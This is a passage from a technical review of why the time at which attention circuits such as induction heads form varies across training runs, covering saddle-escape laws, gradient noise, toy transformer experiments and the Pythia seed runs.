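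Aoyama and colleagues found the opposite trend in language models, which needed fewer updates when the context was longer, but the two setups differ. Muşat and colleagues compute the loss only on the last item, so a longer context only adds distractors. A language model predicts every token, so a longer passage gives it more repetitions to learn from in each update.

How good an approximation is a zero start to a small random one? Suppose a constant push g acts on the weight in addition to the growth at the saddle, so that dv/dt = g + λv. The time to reach c is then

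T = (1/λ) ln[(c + g/λ)/(v₀ + g/λ)]

If λ = 1, c = 1 and g = 0.01, a start at zero takes 4.6 units of time. Random starts with a standard deviation of 0.001 change this by about 2%, and starts ten times smaller change it by 0.2%. Without the push, the variation for a standard deviation of 0.001 is 15%, and shrinking the starts does not reduce the absolute spread. A zero start is therefore a fair substitute for a random one when the random part is small compared with g/λ. In the induction model, the push on γ comes from the attention that the correct label receives when attention is uniform, 1/(2N + 1), so the push weakens and random starts matter more as the context gets longer.

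Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, reduce linear attention even further. They combine the value, key and query weights, along with the input and output weights, into one matrix Γ and train that matrix directly from Γ = 0. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, gradient flow keeps Γ equal to a single number γ(t) times the identity matrix, and

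dγ/dt = ⟨x(1 − γx/L)^(2L−1)⟩

where L is now the number of layers, x is an eigenvalue of the inputs' covariance within one context, and the brackets stand for an average over eigenvalues. At γ = 0 the right-hand side is the average of x, which is positive. The weight starts to grow immediately, so there is no saddle at the start and no initial plateau, and the fixed start leaves no randomness either.

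Even a small random start would barely change the timing here, because the saddle came from multiplying separate weights, and training their product as one matrix removes it. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also has no saddle. It merges the key and query matrices and fixes the value matrix, so its prediction is linear in the one matrix that remains and its squared loss is convex. These models are useful for other purposes, such as predicting how the final loss depends on depth or context length. They can't explain how formation time varies between seeds, because they leave out the escape from a saddle, which is the step that could make it vary.

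### Several saddles in a row

In *Focus and Dilution*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a one-layer transformer with softmax attention. They draw every initial entry of its embedding, query, key and output matrices independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation ε. The training data come from a simple random process in which one token is more frequent than the rest.

Each of the first two stages lasts for a time of order log(1/ε), as under the first law, even though growing four matrices might be expected to take longer than the second law predicts. The difference again comes from softmax, which makes attention nearly uniform while the query and key matrices are near zero. Uniform attention is enough for the model to learn how common each token is, which requires only the embedding and output matrices. These two grow exponentially together while the query and key matrices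 stay near zero. The run then approaches a second saddle, where the embedding and output matrices have reached a useful size and the query and key matrices grow exponentially as a pair.

A product of four factors can thus be learned two factors at a time, if the first two are useful on their own. Language models could learn in a similar way, since Fehlauer and colleagues found that the Pythia runs learn token frequencies before they make much use of context. This makes the first law somewhat more plausible for real attention heads than we would conclude from the linear models. The law may still not hold for induction circuits, which need heads in two layers and can't form in this model.

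Chen and colleagues describe how the duration scales as ε becomes very small, and the effect of the seed disappears in that limit. The seed still matters at larger ε, because a random start adds a term −ln|Z| to ln(1/ε), and this term is negligible by comparison only when ε is extremely small. At ε = 0.001, ln(1/ε) is 6.9 and the added term has a standard deviation of 1.11 if the start amounts to a single random number.

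### When width averages out the start

In a wide network, the random differences among the many starting weights may or may not cancel, depending on how many directions lead out of the saddle at the same speed.

If there is only one such direction, increasing the width doesn't reduce the variation in T. The starting amplitude is a weighted sum of all the starting weights, which are independent normal draws, so it is also normally distributed. Even with a million weights, it has the form σZ, and the standard deviation of T is still 1.11/λ. For example, in a merged key-query matrix like that of Muşat and colleagues, the pattern "attend to the item before" is one direction in the space of matrices, and the starting amplitude along it is a single random number, however large the matrix is.

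If many directions grow at the same rate, the run can leave along any combination of them, and T depends on the combined length of the starting components. In the merged model of Zhang and colleagues, all H heads grow together, so the amplitude is σ times the length of a vector of H independent standard normal draws. When H is large, that length varies little relative to its mean. The standard deviation of T falls from 1.11/λ with one head to 0.40/λ with four and 0.18/λ with 16, and for large H it is close to 1/(λ√(2H)).

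The same reasoning applies to the first two stages in the model of Chen and colleagues. In both, the amplitude is the length of a vector, which has one entry per embedding dimension in the first stage and one per dimension of the query and key vectors in the second. At 64 dimensions, the standard deviation of either stage's duration would be about 0.09 divided by that stage's growth rate, so seeds would hardly differ under gradient flow even though every weight starts at random.

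The layer length w_init in the merged model overstates how much averaging reduces variation between seeds. The key-query weights of H heads have HD² entries, so their total length barely changes from seed to seed. But only H of those components lie along growing directions, and the rest don't affect when the plateau ends.

Averaging also weakens if the growth rates differ, because the fastest-growing component becomes larger relative to the others. Over a plateau in which that component grows 1,000-fold, one with a growth rate 10% lower grows only about 500-fold. The slower component still contributes, but its size relative to the fastest one falls by about half.

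Width has a different effect when heads compete. In the separate model, the head with the largest start grows while the others stay near zero. Having more heads also narrows the spread, because they are unlikely to all start small, and with two or more independent heads the mean under the second law becomes finite. The table compares the two cases by the ratio of the upper quartile of T to the lower. The comparison is for independent heads with the same σ and, under the second law, equal starts within each head, as before.

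| Number of heads | First law, all heads grow together (c/σ = 1,000) | Second law, the largest start wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 1.04 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 1.03 | 1.2 |

The width of a single head can also change the law. Let the key and query vectors each have D independent normal entries, and let the inputs vary equally in all directions. When the weights are near zero, **k** + **q** grows at the rate λv and **k** − **q** shrinks at the same rate, while v changes in proportion to the difference between their squared lengths. At a random start, both lengths are close to σ√(2D). A slightly positive v lengthens **k** + **q**, which makes v increase faster, and this feedback makes v grow exponentially at the rate λσ√(2D). A negative v works just as well because it lengthens **k** − **q** instead, and the head ends up with two signs reversed, which leaves its output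 the same.

For large D, the escape time comes to about

T ≈ [1/(λσ√(2D))] ln(4.6√D/|Z|)

The typical plateau is still proportional to 1/σ, as in the second law, but the random number is now inside a logarithm, as in the first. For a single head with no competitors and D = 100, the coefficient of variation is about 25% and the upper quartile is about 1.35 times the lower. The 3.6-fold ratio holds only for heads whose value, key and query weights start at equal strength, which almost never happens in a wide head with independent random weights.

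## Acquisition times measured in small transformers

Small transformers take so little compute to train that researchers can train hundreds of them and measure the distribution of learning times directly, instead of estimating it from ten runs. Most of these networks learn artificial tasks, and many don't need a full induction circuit to do so. Researchers can still use them to test whether a theory predicts how widely learning times vary across seeds, or only the typical time.

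### A long tail from the starting attention

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of items, each labelled +1 or −1. The last item was an unlabelled copy of an earlier one, and the network had to give its label. Because each label is in the same token as its item, the network needs no previous-token head and performs only the induction head's step.

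They reduced the attention layer to two numbers. The match strength β sets how much more attention the matching item receives than any other, and the copy strength w sets how strongly the attended labels affect the prediction. With N items in the context, the matching item receives a share e^β/(e^β + N − 1) of the attention. Early in training, gradient flow gives

dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N) w e^β

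Here c₁ is the average probability that the rest of the network gives a training item the wrong label. It starts at ½ and falls as the network memorises the labels. The other coefficient, c₂, also starts near ½ and stays below 1.

Learning is slow at first because of the factor 1/N. The network doesn't start at a saddle, though, because w grows even when w and β are both zero. A context rarely contains equal numbers of the two labels, and the last item, which copies one of the others at random, is slightly more likely to have the majority label. Copying the average label therefore helps a little even when attention is uniform. Once w is positive, β grows too, and each increase in β makes both grow faster.

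If the network can't memorise, w starts at zero and β starts at a small value β₀, the learning time is approximately

T ≈ N√(2π) e^(−β₀)

Nguyen and Reddy conclude that normally distributed values of β₀ produce a long tail of slow runs. The slowest 1% of runs take at least 1.26 times as long as the median run if the standard deviation of β₀ is 0.1, and at least ten times as long if it is 1. But the formula assumes that the magnitude of β₀ is much smaller than 1, and within that range the tail is short. For strongly negative β₀, Nguyen and Reddy find that T grows in proportion to e^(−2β₀), which lengthens the tail.

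This tail has a different cause from the tails in the escape laws, where the slowest runs start closest to the saddle. Here, a run that starts at exactly zero takes an ordinary time to learn. A run is very slow only if its attention is initially biased against the matching item.

Nguyen and Reddy tested the formula on the full transformer, drawing new items at every step to prevent memorisation. They trained at least about 100 seeds at each context length and recorded when accuracy on new items passed 95%. The median time grew in proportion to N, as predicted, and the histograms had long tails. They found the same pattern in a two-layer transformer, using about 30 seeds per context length.

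The theory thus predicted how the typical time changes with context length and roughly the shape of the distribution, but not its width. Predicting the width would require the distribution of β₀ in the full transformer, and Nguyen and Reddy judged the tail only by the shape of the histograms. Their formula also implies that the relative spread should be the same at every context length, since N only multiplies the time, but they didn't test this.

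The experiment also does not show that the starting weights caused the whole tail, because the training data differed between runs as well. Nguyen and Reddy confirmed the exponential dependence on β₀ by solving their two equations numerically. Plotting each transformer's learning time against its initial match strength would show how much of the spread the starting weights explain.

### Runs that learn early or never

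When the training items come from a fixed set, the network can memorise their labels instead of using the context. Nguyen and Reddy call the number of items in the set the task diversity, K. With a context of 100 items, their transformer memorised when K was far below about 10,000 and learned to use the context when K was far above it. Near that threshold, some seeds memorised and others learned to use the context.

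The reduced equations explain this split as a race. As the network memorises, c₁ falls, which reduces the remaining error and slows the growth of w and β. The network learns to use the context at the time τ when

2∫c₁ dt = N√(2π) e^(−β₀), integrating from 0 to τ

A network can make progress towards using the context only until memorisation removes the error. If the network eventually memorises everything, this progress levels off at a ceiling. The amount of progress needed depends on the seed, and a seed that needs more than the ceiling never learns to use the context.

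Suppose c₁ decays exponentially with time constant s. A seed that needs half the ceiling learns at 0.7s, one that needs 90% learns at 2.3s, one that needs 99% learns at 4.6s, and one that needs 101% never learns. Very late learning is therefore rare, because it happens only in seeds whose requirement is just below the ceiling.

Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 seeds near the threshold. At K = 9,666, runs either learned fairly early or didn't learn within about 450,000 steps, with few in between. When they trained the memorising part of the network separately, three seeds gave almost identical curves. This suggests that the difference between runs arises in the attention head.

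The theory also predicted that the threshold would grow as N^(1/0.7), or N^1.43, because the ceiling grew as K^0.7 in the separate memorisation experiments. The measured exponent was 1.41. The threshold also depends on the seed, since lowering β₀ by 0.1 raises it by about 15%. This explains why there is a mixed range, but without the distribution of β₀ the theory can't predict what share of seeds succeed at a given K.

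*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) supports the idea of a race between memorisation and generalisation. In its experiments, memorisation took longer as the data became more diverse, while the time the generalising circuit took to form stayed about the same. It also reports a second threshold set by the network's capacity, so speed may not explain every transition between the two.

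#### A saddle from balanced labels

Nguyen and Reddy could create a saddle by giving every context exactly equal numbers of the two labels. The average label then carries no information, and near the start the loss falls only through the product w(e^β − 1). If w and β both become positive, the network learns the task. If both become negative, it attends to every item except the match and reverses their average label. This poor solution lowers the loss only slightly, because the remaining items include one fewer of the correct label.

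The sign of the starting value therefore matters here, unlike in the simple two-weight model. With about 20 seeds at each K, many more transformers failed than in the ordinary task, and some settled at intermediate accuracy. The theory predicted more failures but not how many. The experiment shows that a small change in the data can determine whether a network starts at a saddle.

#### Success rates at the end of training

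A split between successful and failed runs can make the effect of model size look sudden. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on addition problems of length up to 35 and tested them at length 40. They used hundreds of seeds and varied the number of layers and attention heads. At many sizes, the runs formed a high-accuracy cluster and a low-accuracy cluster.

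As the networks grew, the share of runs scoring above 20% mostly rose gradually, but the most common score jumped. A researcher who trains one seed per size could therefore see either a sudden breakthrough or a smooth improvement. Some changes were abrupt even across all seeds. The cluster of successful runs first appeared when the networks reached three layers or two heads per layer, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as the minimum capacity for the task.

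Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They made 80 copies, each with different random weights in the last attention layer and output layer, and trained them on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When MMLU made up 10% of the mix, some copies scored near zero because they hadn't learned the answer format, while others scored 25% (the rate for guessing) or more. All the copies of a model three times larger scored around 25% or more on the same mix. The two clusters remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so they weren't caused by a threshold in the accuracy metric.

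Zhao and colleagues report outcomes at the end of training, not learning times, and offer no theory that predicts the typical time or its spread. But variation in learning times could produce the same pattern. Suppose training stops at step 50,000 and the natural logarithm of the learning time is normally distributed across seeds with a standard deviation of 1. If the median time is 100,000 steps, 24% of runs succeed. If a larger model halves the median, 50% succeed, and if a still larger one halves it again, 76% do.

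However, some failed runs may never succeed, even with more training. A network can fit the training problems with a method that doesn't work for longer ones, much as Nguyen and Reddy's networks memorised labels. To tell late runs from permanent failures, researchers would need to save checkpoints and continue training the runs that failed.

### Predicting the typical time

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, derived how long a plateau lasts when a model must learn to attend to one token among many. Their toy model receives n tokens, each a list of d random numbers, and must output a fixed linear function of the last token, so it has to learn both the function and which token to attend to.

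Under gradient flow, two numbers describe its progress. One, w, measures how well its weights match the correct function. The other, a, is the amount by which the last token's attention score exceeds the others. Near the start,

dw/dt = (1 + a)/(n√d)

da/dt = w/(n√d)

Uniform attention lets w start growing from zero, as it does for the copying weight in Muşat and colleagues' model, and w and a then accelerate each other. If the plateau ends when the loss has fallen by a fraction ε, it lasts approximately

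T ≈ ½ n√d ln(ε n√d)

In this theory, both numbers start at exactly zero, so every run has the same plateau. Random starting values would make little difference under the same equations. Because 1 + a + w grows exponentially, a random addition of 0.1 to its starting value shifts the time by about 0.1n√d, or about 2.5% of the plateau with 512 tokens, 64 numbers per token and ε = 0.8. In a real transformer, the attention score comes from a product of key and query weights, which could create a saddle and increase the spread across runs.

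Zucchet and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers on a more realistic version of this task and on associative recall. In the recall task, the model reads pairs of tokens, then the first token of one pair, and must produce the second. This normally requires an induction circuit. The table gives the effect of doubling each quantity, calculated from their fitted power laws and leaving out the logarithm in the theoretical formula. For recall, the quantities are the number of pairs and the vocabulary size.

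| Case | Effect of doubling the length on plateau time | Effect of doubling the dimension or vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |
| Simulated toy model | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |
| Transformer, attending to one token | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| Transformer, associative recall | 4.8 times | 1.7 times |

The theory fits its own toy model almost perfectly, but for transformers it predicts only the direction of each effect. Power laws still fit the transformers' acquisition times closely, but the theory didn't predict the exponents. Changing the optimiser changed the exponents. Learning was much slower with plain stochastic gradient descent than with Adam, the optimiser used in the main experiments.

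Repeating the relevant token within a sequence shortened the plateau, as the theory predicts. Doubling the number of repeats halved the time in the toy model and cut it by about 43% in the transformers. On recall, repetition within a context made learning up to four times faster. These results support the theory's account of what controls the typical time, but they don't show how much the time varies between seeds.

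Length may affect recall so strongly because the model has to learn two attention patterns together. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that each pattern adds to the exponent, which was 2.25. Muşat and colleagues proved that formation time grows with the square of context length in their induction model. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, which requires only the matching pattern, formation time grew in direct proportion to context length.

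Zucchet and colleagues saw both attention patterns appear at the same time. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) found previous-token heads in one stage of a small language model's training and induction heads in the next (*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*). They divided training into stages using a measure of how many small weight changes leave the loss unchanged, and retraining with other seeds gave similar divisions. Their theory gives a reason to expect stages but doesn't predict when they occur or how much their timing varies.

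### Removing the delay

Interventions during training can show which part of a circuit delays its formation. Singh and colleagues trained an image-labelling network while holding chosen activations at the values a finished circuit would produce, a method they call clamping. They applied it to the network's strongest induction head.

| What they supplied | What remained to learn | What happened to the loss |
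|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the preceding token | Everything else | A similar plateau and drop |
| The whole output of the first layer | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | The first layer and matching | A small plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| The first layer and copying | Matching | A nearly exponential decline |
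| The first layer and matching | Copying | A smooth exponential decline |

Singh and colleagues concluded that the first layer's previous-token step, the matching and the copying have to form together. Supplying the right attention to the preceding token wasn't enough to remove the delay, because the first layer still had to learn to pass on that token's information.

They compared the clamped networks with a loss that depends on a product of three vectors, which has a plateau much like that of the three-weight system. Fixing one vector at its final value speeds up learning but still leaves a drop in the loss, while fixing two makes the loss decline smoothly and exponentially. The clamped networks behaved in much the same way, which is stronger evidence for a saddle than the shape of one loss curve.

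Adding image classes slowed the matching part of the circuit but not the copying part, and adding labels did the reverse. Both changes delayed the full circuit. The comparison explains why the circuit forms slowly and which changes to the data delay it, but it gives no formula for the typical time or the spread. If a product of three factors causes the plateau, fixing one of them should also narrow the spread between seeds. Repeating the clamping experiments from many random starts would test this.

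#### Supplying an attention pattern

Baherwani and colleagues took a similar approach with their linear map. Each row of a matrix A records which three of the 16 input bits one output bit depends on. The loss fell in a series of sudden drops, and two heads learned a row together during one of them.

Different seeds learned the rows in different orders and at different times. Every row contains three inputs, so the rows should be about equally hard, and small random differences could easily decide the order. But Baherwani and colleagues drew a matrix for each training run. If the seeds they compared also had different matrices, the seeds alone can't account for the differences in order. They also don't report how widely the learning times varied, although one run could provide 16 of them.

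Adding a multiple of A to every head's attention scores steered attention towards the correct inputs from the first step, and the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once. On a harder version with eight inputs per output, an ordinary network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while one with the correct pattern finished in under 1,000. On cellular automata, a similar intervention cut the plateau to about 100 steps, regardless of context length.

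These results show that finding the right attention pattern takes most of the time, and that combining the selected bits is easy by comparison. They don't distinguish between the two escape laws, because the intervention starts the network far from any saddle, where both laws predict a short plateau. Baherwani and colleagues had no theory of timing, so they didn't predict the typical learning time or its spread.

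### Three seeds per condition

*Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a plateau was a saddle and reports how much the plateau's length varied. In the paper's task, each six-character string has K possible answers, and a two-character selector determines which is correct. A four-layer transformer first learned the possible answers and gave each the same probability. Its loss stayed at log K for thousands of steps, then fell sharply when the model began to use the selector. The pairings never changed, so the model had to memorise them instead of copying from the context.

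Sahasrabudhe defines the time of learning as the first step at which the loss falls below half of log K. The table lists every condition in which all three seeds succeeded within 50,000 steps.

| Training examples | K | Learning rate | Mean time in steps | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.005 | 2,850 | 1,727 | 61% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.007 | 3,250 | 2,295 | 71% |
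| 5,000 | 5 | 0.010 | 2,183 | 504 | 23% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.003 | 5,950 | 2,299 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.005 | 9,867 | 3,838 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.007 | 8,533 | 1,893 | 22% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.002 | 5,750 | 1,316 | 23% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.003 | 30,300 | 8,497 | 28% |
| 36,000 | 36 | 0.001 | 10,867 | 3,349 | 31% |

With only three seeds per row, the differences between the nine coefficients mean little, and all of them could come from the same underlying value of about 40%. The true spread may be larger, because the table excludes conditions in which any run took more than 50,000 steps.

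Sahasrabudhe attributes the variation to the time a run needs to find a shallow way out of a saddle. Measurements of the loss surface support the existence of a saddle. During the plateau with K = 20, the loss curved downward in at least one direction, with a curvature of about −0.005, while the steepest upward curvature was 2.8. After the network had learned the task, no downward-curving direction remained. Successive weight updates pointed in almost unrelated directions on the plateau, then lined up when the loss began to fall.

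The saddle plausibly explains why the runs vary, but Sahasrabudhe doesn't derive how much they should vary. Under the escape law for two weights, a coefficient of variation of 40% would require starting amplitudes only about eight times smaller than the size at which the plateau ends. The measured curvature also predicts the wrong typical time. At a learning rate of 0.001, plain gradient descent would need about 200,000 steps to multiply its distance from the saddle by 2.7, but the transformer left the plateau after about 4,000 steps. Its optimiser, AdamW, enlarges small gradients, which may explain the difference.

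The theory predicts neither the typical time nor the spread. The typical time comes from a fitted curve, in which it grows as the number of training examples to the power 1.19. The height of the plateau, log K, does follow directly from the task.

The results in the table also conflict with gradient flow, under which a higher learning rate should shorten the plateau proportionally. With 20,000 examples, raising the rate from 0.002 to 0.003 should have cut the mean from 5,750 steps to about 3,800, but it rose to 30,300. Sahasrabudhe suggests that gradient noise keeps runs near the saddle. In a separate test with one seed, raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002 made the plateau 3.6 times longer. Smaller batches, which have noisier gradients, made it up to 1.8 times longer, measured in examples processed, but each batch size had only one run, and changing the seed alone can make that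 much difference.

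## Data order and gradient noise as sources of timing differences

Each update in a real run uses the gradient of one batch, which is the average gradient that gradient flow follows plus an error:

gₖ = ∇L(θₖ) + ξₖ

The error ξₖ averages to zero over all possible batches. Its variance is about G/B, where G is the variance of single-sequence gradients and B is the number of sequences in the batch. Pythia uses 1,024 sequences per batch, so the standard deviation of the error is 32 times smaller than for a single sequence.

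Runs that see different batches have different gradient errors, which make their weights differ slightly. Near a saddle point, this difference grows exponentially along the direction that leads away from the saddle, so it can change how long the plateau lasts.

### The escape law with noise

Let x be a run's distance from the saddle along the growing direction, with starting amplitude x₀. Without noise, x grows at the rate λx. Batch noise adds a random push at every moment:

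dx = λx dt + s dW

W is a continuous random walk whose variance grows by 1 per unit of time, and s sets the size of the pushes. For plain gradient steps with learning rate η, s² = ηG/B, with G measured along the growing direction. Dividing out the exponential growth leaves only the noise:

d(x e^(−λt)) = s e^(−λt) dW

Integrating from 0 to t gives

x(t) = e^(λt) [x₀ + s ∫ e^(−λu) dW(u)]

The noise term in the brackets is a sum of independent normal pushes, so it is normal too. Its mean is zero and its variance is s²(1 − e^(−2λt))/(2λ), which levels off at s²/(2λ). If N is its final value, the run ends up where a noiseless run would have been if it had started at x₀ + N. The plateau lasts

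T ≈ (1/λ) ln(c/|x₀ + N|)

where c is again the size at which the loss visibly falls.

The noise matters mostly at the beginning, because later noise has less time to grow. N reaches 95% of its final variance by time 1.5/λ. Noise also lets a run escape if it starts exactly on the saddle, where it would stay forever under gradient flow. Yuri Kifer (1981) proved in *The Exit Problem for Small Random Perturbations of Dynamical Systems with a Hyperbolic Fixed Point* that this escape takes about (1/λ) ln(1/s) when the noise is very small.

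If x₀ is normal with standard deviation σ, then x₀ + N is normal with variance σ² + s²/(2λ). The share of that variance due to the starting weights is

σ² / (σ² + s²/(2λ))

Suppose λ is 0.005 per step, c is 1, σ is 0.001 and each step adds a random push with standard deviation s = 0.0001. Then s²/(2λ) = 10⁻⁸/0.01 = 10⁻⁶, the same as σ², so the starting weights account for half of the variance. The plateau lasts about 1,440 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 222 steps. Without noise, the mean would be about 1,510 steps, with the same standard deviation.

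Formation dates alone therefore can't distinguish a random start from early noise. Both make the amplitude a normal variable, so T has the same form of distribution whichever one produces the variance. Setting σ = 0.0014 with no noise would fit a histogram of dates from a thousand seeds just as well as the example above.

#### When the start and the noise combine

Under this law, even an experiment that varies the starting weights and the noise separately would find that some of the variance in T depends on their combination, because the plateau is long when x₀ and N nearly cancel. The table divides the variance of T into the parts explained by the starting weights alone, by the noise alone, and by their combination. These figures are calculated from the law, not measured.

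| Starting weights' share of the amplitude variance | Variance of T from starting weights alone | From noise alone | From the combination | Spread among runs with the same starting weights, relative to all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 83% | 0% | 17% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 51% | 0.4% | 49% | 0.70 |
| 50% | 11% | 11% | 78% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.4% | 51% | 49% | 1.00 |

In the worked example, runs with the same starting weights would typically still have a standard deviation of about 209 steps, compared with 222 for all runs. A researcher who saw such a small reduction might conclude that the starting weights hardly matter, even though they account for half of the variance in the amplitude.

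The table assumes that a given sequence of batches pushes every run equally in the same direction. In a real transformer, different starting weights can favour different heads, so the same batch may help one run and hinder another. The combination of starting weights and batch order would then matter even more.

#### Noise that vanishes at the saddle

The law also assumes that gradient noise has constant size, which is false at the simplest saddle in this subject. One example is the two-weight loss ½(y − ab)², where the target y varies between examples and averages 1. An example's gradient with respect to a is −(y − ab)b, which is zero whenever b is zero. At a = b = 0, every example has a zero gradient, so there is no noise to move the run off the saddle.

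Near that saddle, noise varies the growth rate instead of adding to the amplitude. The equation becomes

dx = λx dt + m x dW

where m is the size of the random variation in the growth rate. The logarithm of x then follows a random walk with an average upward speed of λ − m²/2. Noise of this kind slows the typical run, and it contributes to the spread throughout the plateau. With λ = 0.005, σ = 0.001, c = 1 and m = 0.02, the mean plateau rises from about 1,510 to 1,570 steps and the standard deviation from 222 to about 284.

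The right equation depends on why the gradient vanishes. On Sahasrabudhe's plateau, the model gives equal probability to K possible answers, and the gradients of examples with different answers cancel on average. A single batch won't contain each answer equally often, so its gradient can still change the weights. An induction circuit could involve both kinds of noise if some of its weights are near zero while others are already useful.

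Random noise of constant size also shortens the long plateaus that the three-weight law predicts for equal starts. With dv = λv² dt + s dW, the mean escape time is at most 6.3/(λs)^(2/3) from any starting value, including those with the wrong sign. For λ = 1 and s = 0.001, this bound is about 630 units of time. Without noise, and with starting amplitudes around 0.01, the slowest 1% of runs would take about 8,000 units or more. Batch noise could therefore hide the long tail of escape times that distinguishes the three-weight law from the two-weight law.

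### Two changes in every standard Pythia run

The ten standard runs at each Pythia size can't show how much of the timing difference comes from the starting weights, because the batch composition changed along with them. Van der Wal and colleagues call both "initial conditions" in their abstract, so a reader could easily attribute a result to initialisation alone.

The formation time of a run can be written as

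T = μ + W + D + I + R

where μ is the overall mean, W is the effect of the starting weights, D is the effect of the data order, I is the effect of their particular combination, and R covers everything else, such as rounding differences between computers. Each standard run has its own weights and its own data order, so the variance across the ten runs estimates only the sum Var(W) + Var(D) + Var(I) + Var(R). More runs of the same kind would make the sum more precise without dividing it.

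This confound matters most where the runs differ in timing. The nine 14M runs that Rivière and Trott examined all had their largest change in attention between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so neither the starting weights nor the data order can have varied the timing widely. The digit-copying times that Baherwani and colleagues collected are spread across training, and the cause could be the starting weights, the data order or a combination of the two.

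### Pythia runs meant to change one factor

EleutherAI released runs intended to separate the effects of data order from those of starting weights. The model card for *pythia-160m-seed1* lists three "data-seed" runs, described as having the original model's starting weights and a new data order, and three "weight-seed" runs, described as having new starting weights and the original data order. All six have 160 million parameters and the usual 154 checkpoints.

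The description of the weight-seed runs appears to be wrong. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared the released weights in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* and found that the step-0 checkpoints contain new random weights, but the step-1 weights are exactly those of the original Pythia-160M. The learning rate is zero at the first update, so training can't have caused the change.

Tang and colleagues also checked that the later checkpoints descend from the step-1 weights. The model's embedding table has some unused rows, which training only shrinks. In all three weight-seed runs, these rows pointed in almost exactly the same direction at the end of training as at step 1. The researchers compared data orders by checking which rare tokens' rows had not yet changed at early checkpoints, since a different order would have exposed the model to different rare tokens by then. The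 weight-seed runs had the same data order as the original.

#### An accidental test of sensitivity

The weight-seed runs therefore have the same starting weights and data as the original, but they did not repeat its training exactly. Pythia's optimiser, Adam, keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them in every update. In the weight-seed runs, Adam apparently computed the first gradient from the new random weights and kept it in memory after those weights were replaced with the original ones.

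As a result, the first update that moved the weights had a cosine similarity of only 0.67 with the original's, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Tang and colleagues tested their explanation on one set of weights whose first gradient they could calculate exactly. The predicted update had a cosine similarity of 0.997 with the real one.

This early disturbance was small and brief. Because of warm-up, Pythia's learning rate at the second update is less than a thousandth of its peak, and at Adam's usual settings a gradient's direct effect on later updates largely fades within about a hundred steps. Yet the final weights of the weight-seed runs were about as far from the original run's as those of the data-seed runs. Early differences evidently grow during training, although the distance between final weights doesn't show how much the timing of circuit formation changed.

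Comparing the original run with the three weight-seed runs could directly test gradient flow's prediction that induction heads form at the same time in all four. If the heads formed at clearly different steps, the disturbance to the early updates must have been enough to shift the formation time.

#### A study that relied on the labels

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, used the six separate-seed runs before Tang and colleagues published their check. They measured how much each training example moved the weights towards their final values:

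Influence of a batch = ‖θ* − θₜ‖² − ‖θ* − θₜ₊₁‖²

where θ* stands for the final weights. Literary texts tended to be more influential early in training, and scientific and technical texts later. This pattern was very similar across the weight-seed runs and varied somewhat more across the data-seed runs, so Nishida and colleagues suggested that data order may matter more than initialisation.

If the released weight-seed runs never trained from new weights, that comparison does not measure the effect of initialisation. It does show that changing the data order altered the pattern more than briefly disturbing the optimiser did. Nishida and colleagues also measured the influence of data rather than the formation of circuits, so even correctly labelled runs would not have answered the question of timing.

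#### The runs that now exist

Tang and colleagues did three new training runs with new starting weights but the original data order, and repeated the original run twice.

| Runs with 160M parameters | Starting weights | Data order |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original |
| Nine standard seeds | New in each run | New in each run |
| Three data-seed runs | Original | New in each run |
| Three weight-seed runs, as described | New in each run | Original |
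| Three weight-seed runs, as Tang and colleagues found them | Original | Original |
| Three retrained runs | New in each run | Original |
| Two repeats of the original | Original | Original |

The retrained runs don't exactly match the released ones. Tang and colleagues used eight GPUs instead of 32, which changes the order in which numbers are added and therefore how the results are rounded. One of the three retrained runs and one of the repeats also used newer software with a different learning-rate schedule. That schedule differs mainly late in training, so it should hardly affect circuits that form in the first few thousand steps.

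In one repeat of a training run, Tang and colleagues used the same software version as in the original, which gives an idea of how much difference rounding alone can make. They were studying subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's preference, such as a liking for dogs, by training on number sequences the other model generated. The preference passed between the repeat and the original only about as well as between models with the same starting weights and different data orders. But each model's ability to pass a preference to a copy of itself changed in a similar way over training.

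That similarity hints that two runs can reach a change at about the same time even after they have diverged. But the evidence comes from a single repeat, and the change happens tens of thousands of steps after induction heads form.

The data-seed runs are also flawed. EleutherAI meant each one to use the same data order as the standard seed with the same number, but Tang and colleagues found that the orders don't match. If they did, the original run, data-seed 1, retrained weight-seed 1 and standard seed 1 would cover every combination of two sets of starting weights and two data orders. Without all four combinations, we can use these runs to estimate the effect of changing either factor from the original, but not how the two effects combine.

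### Crossed designs in other models

A crossed design trains a model with every pairing of starting weights and data order, so four of each takes 16 runs. Comparing the average formation time for each set of weights shows the effect of the weights, and comparing the average for each data order shows the effect of the order. The remaining variation comes from the interaction between the two and from rounding differences. Separating these requires repeating some runs with the same weights and data order.

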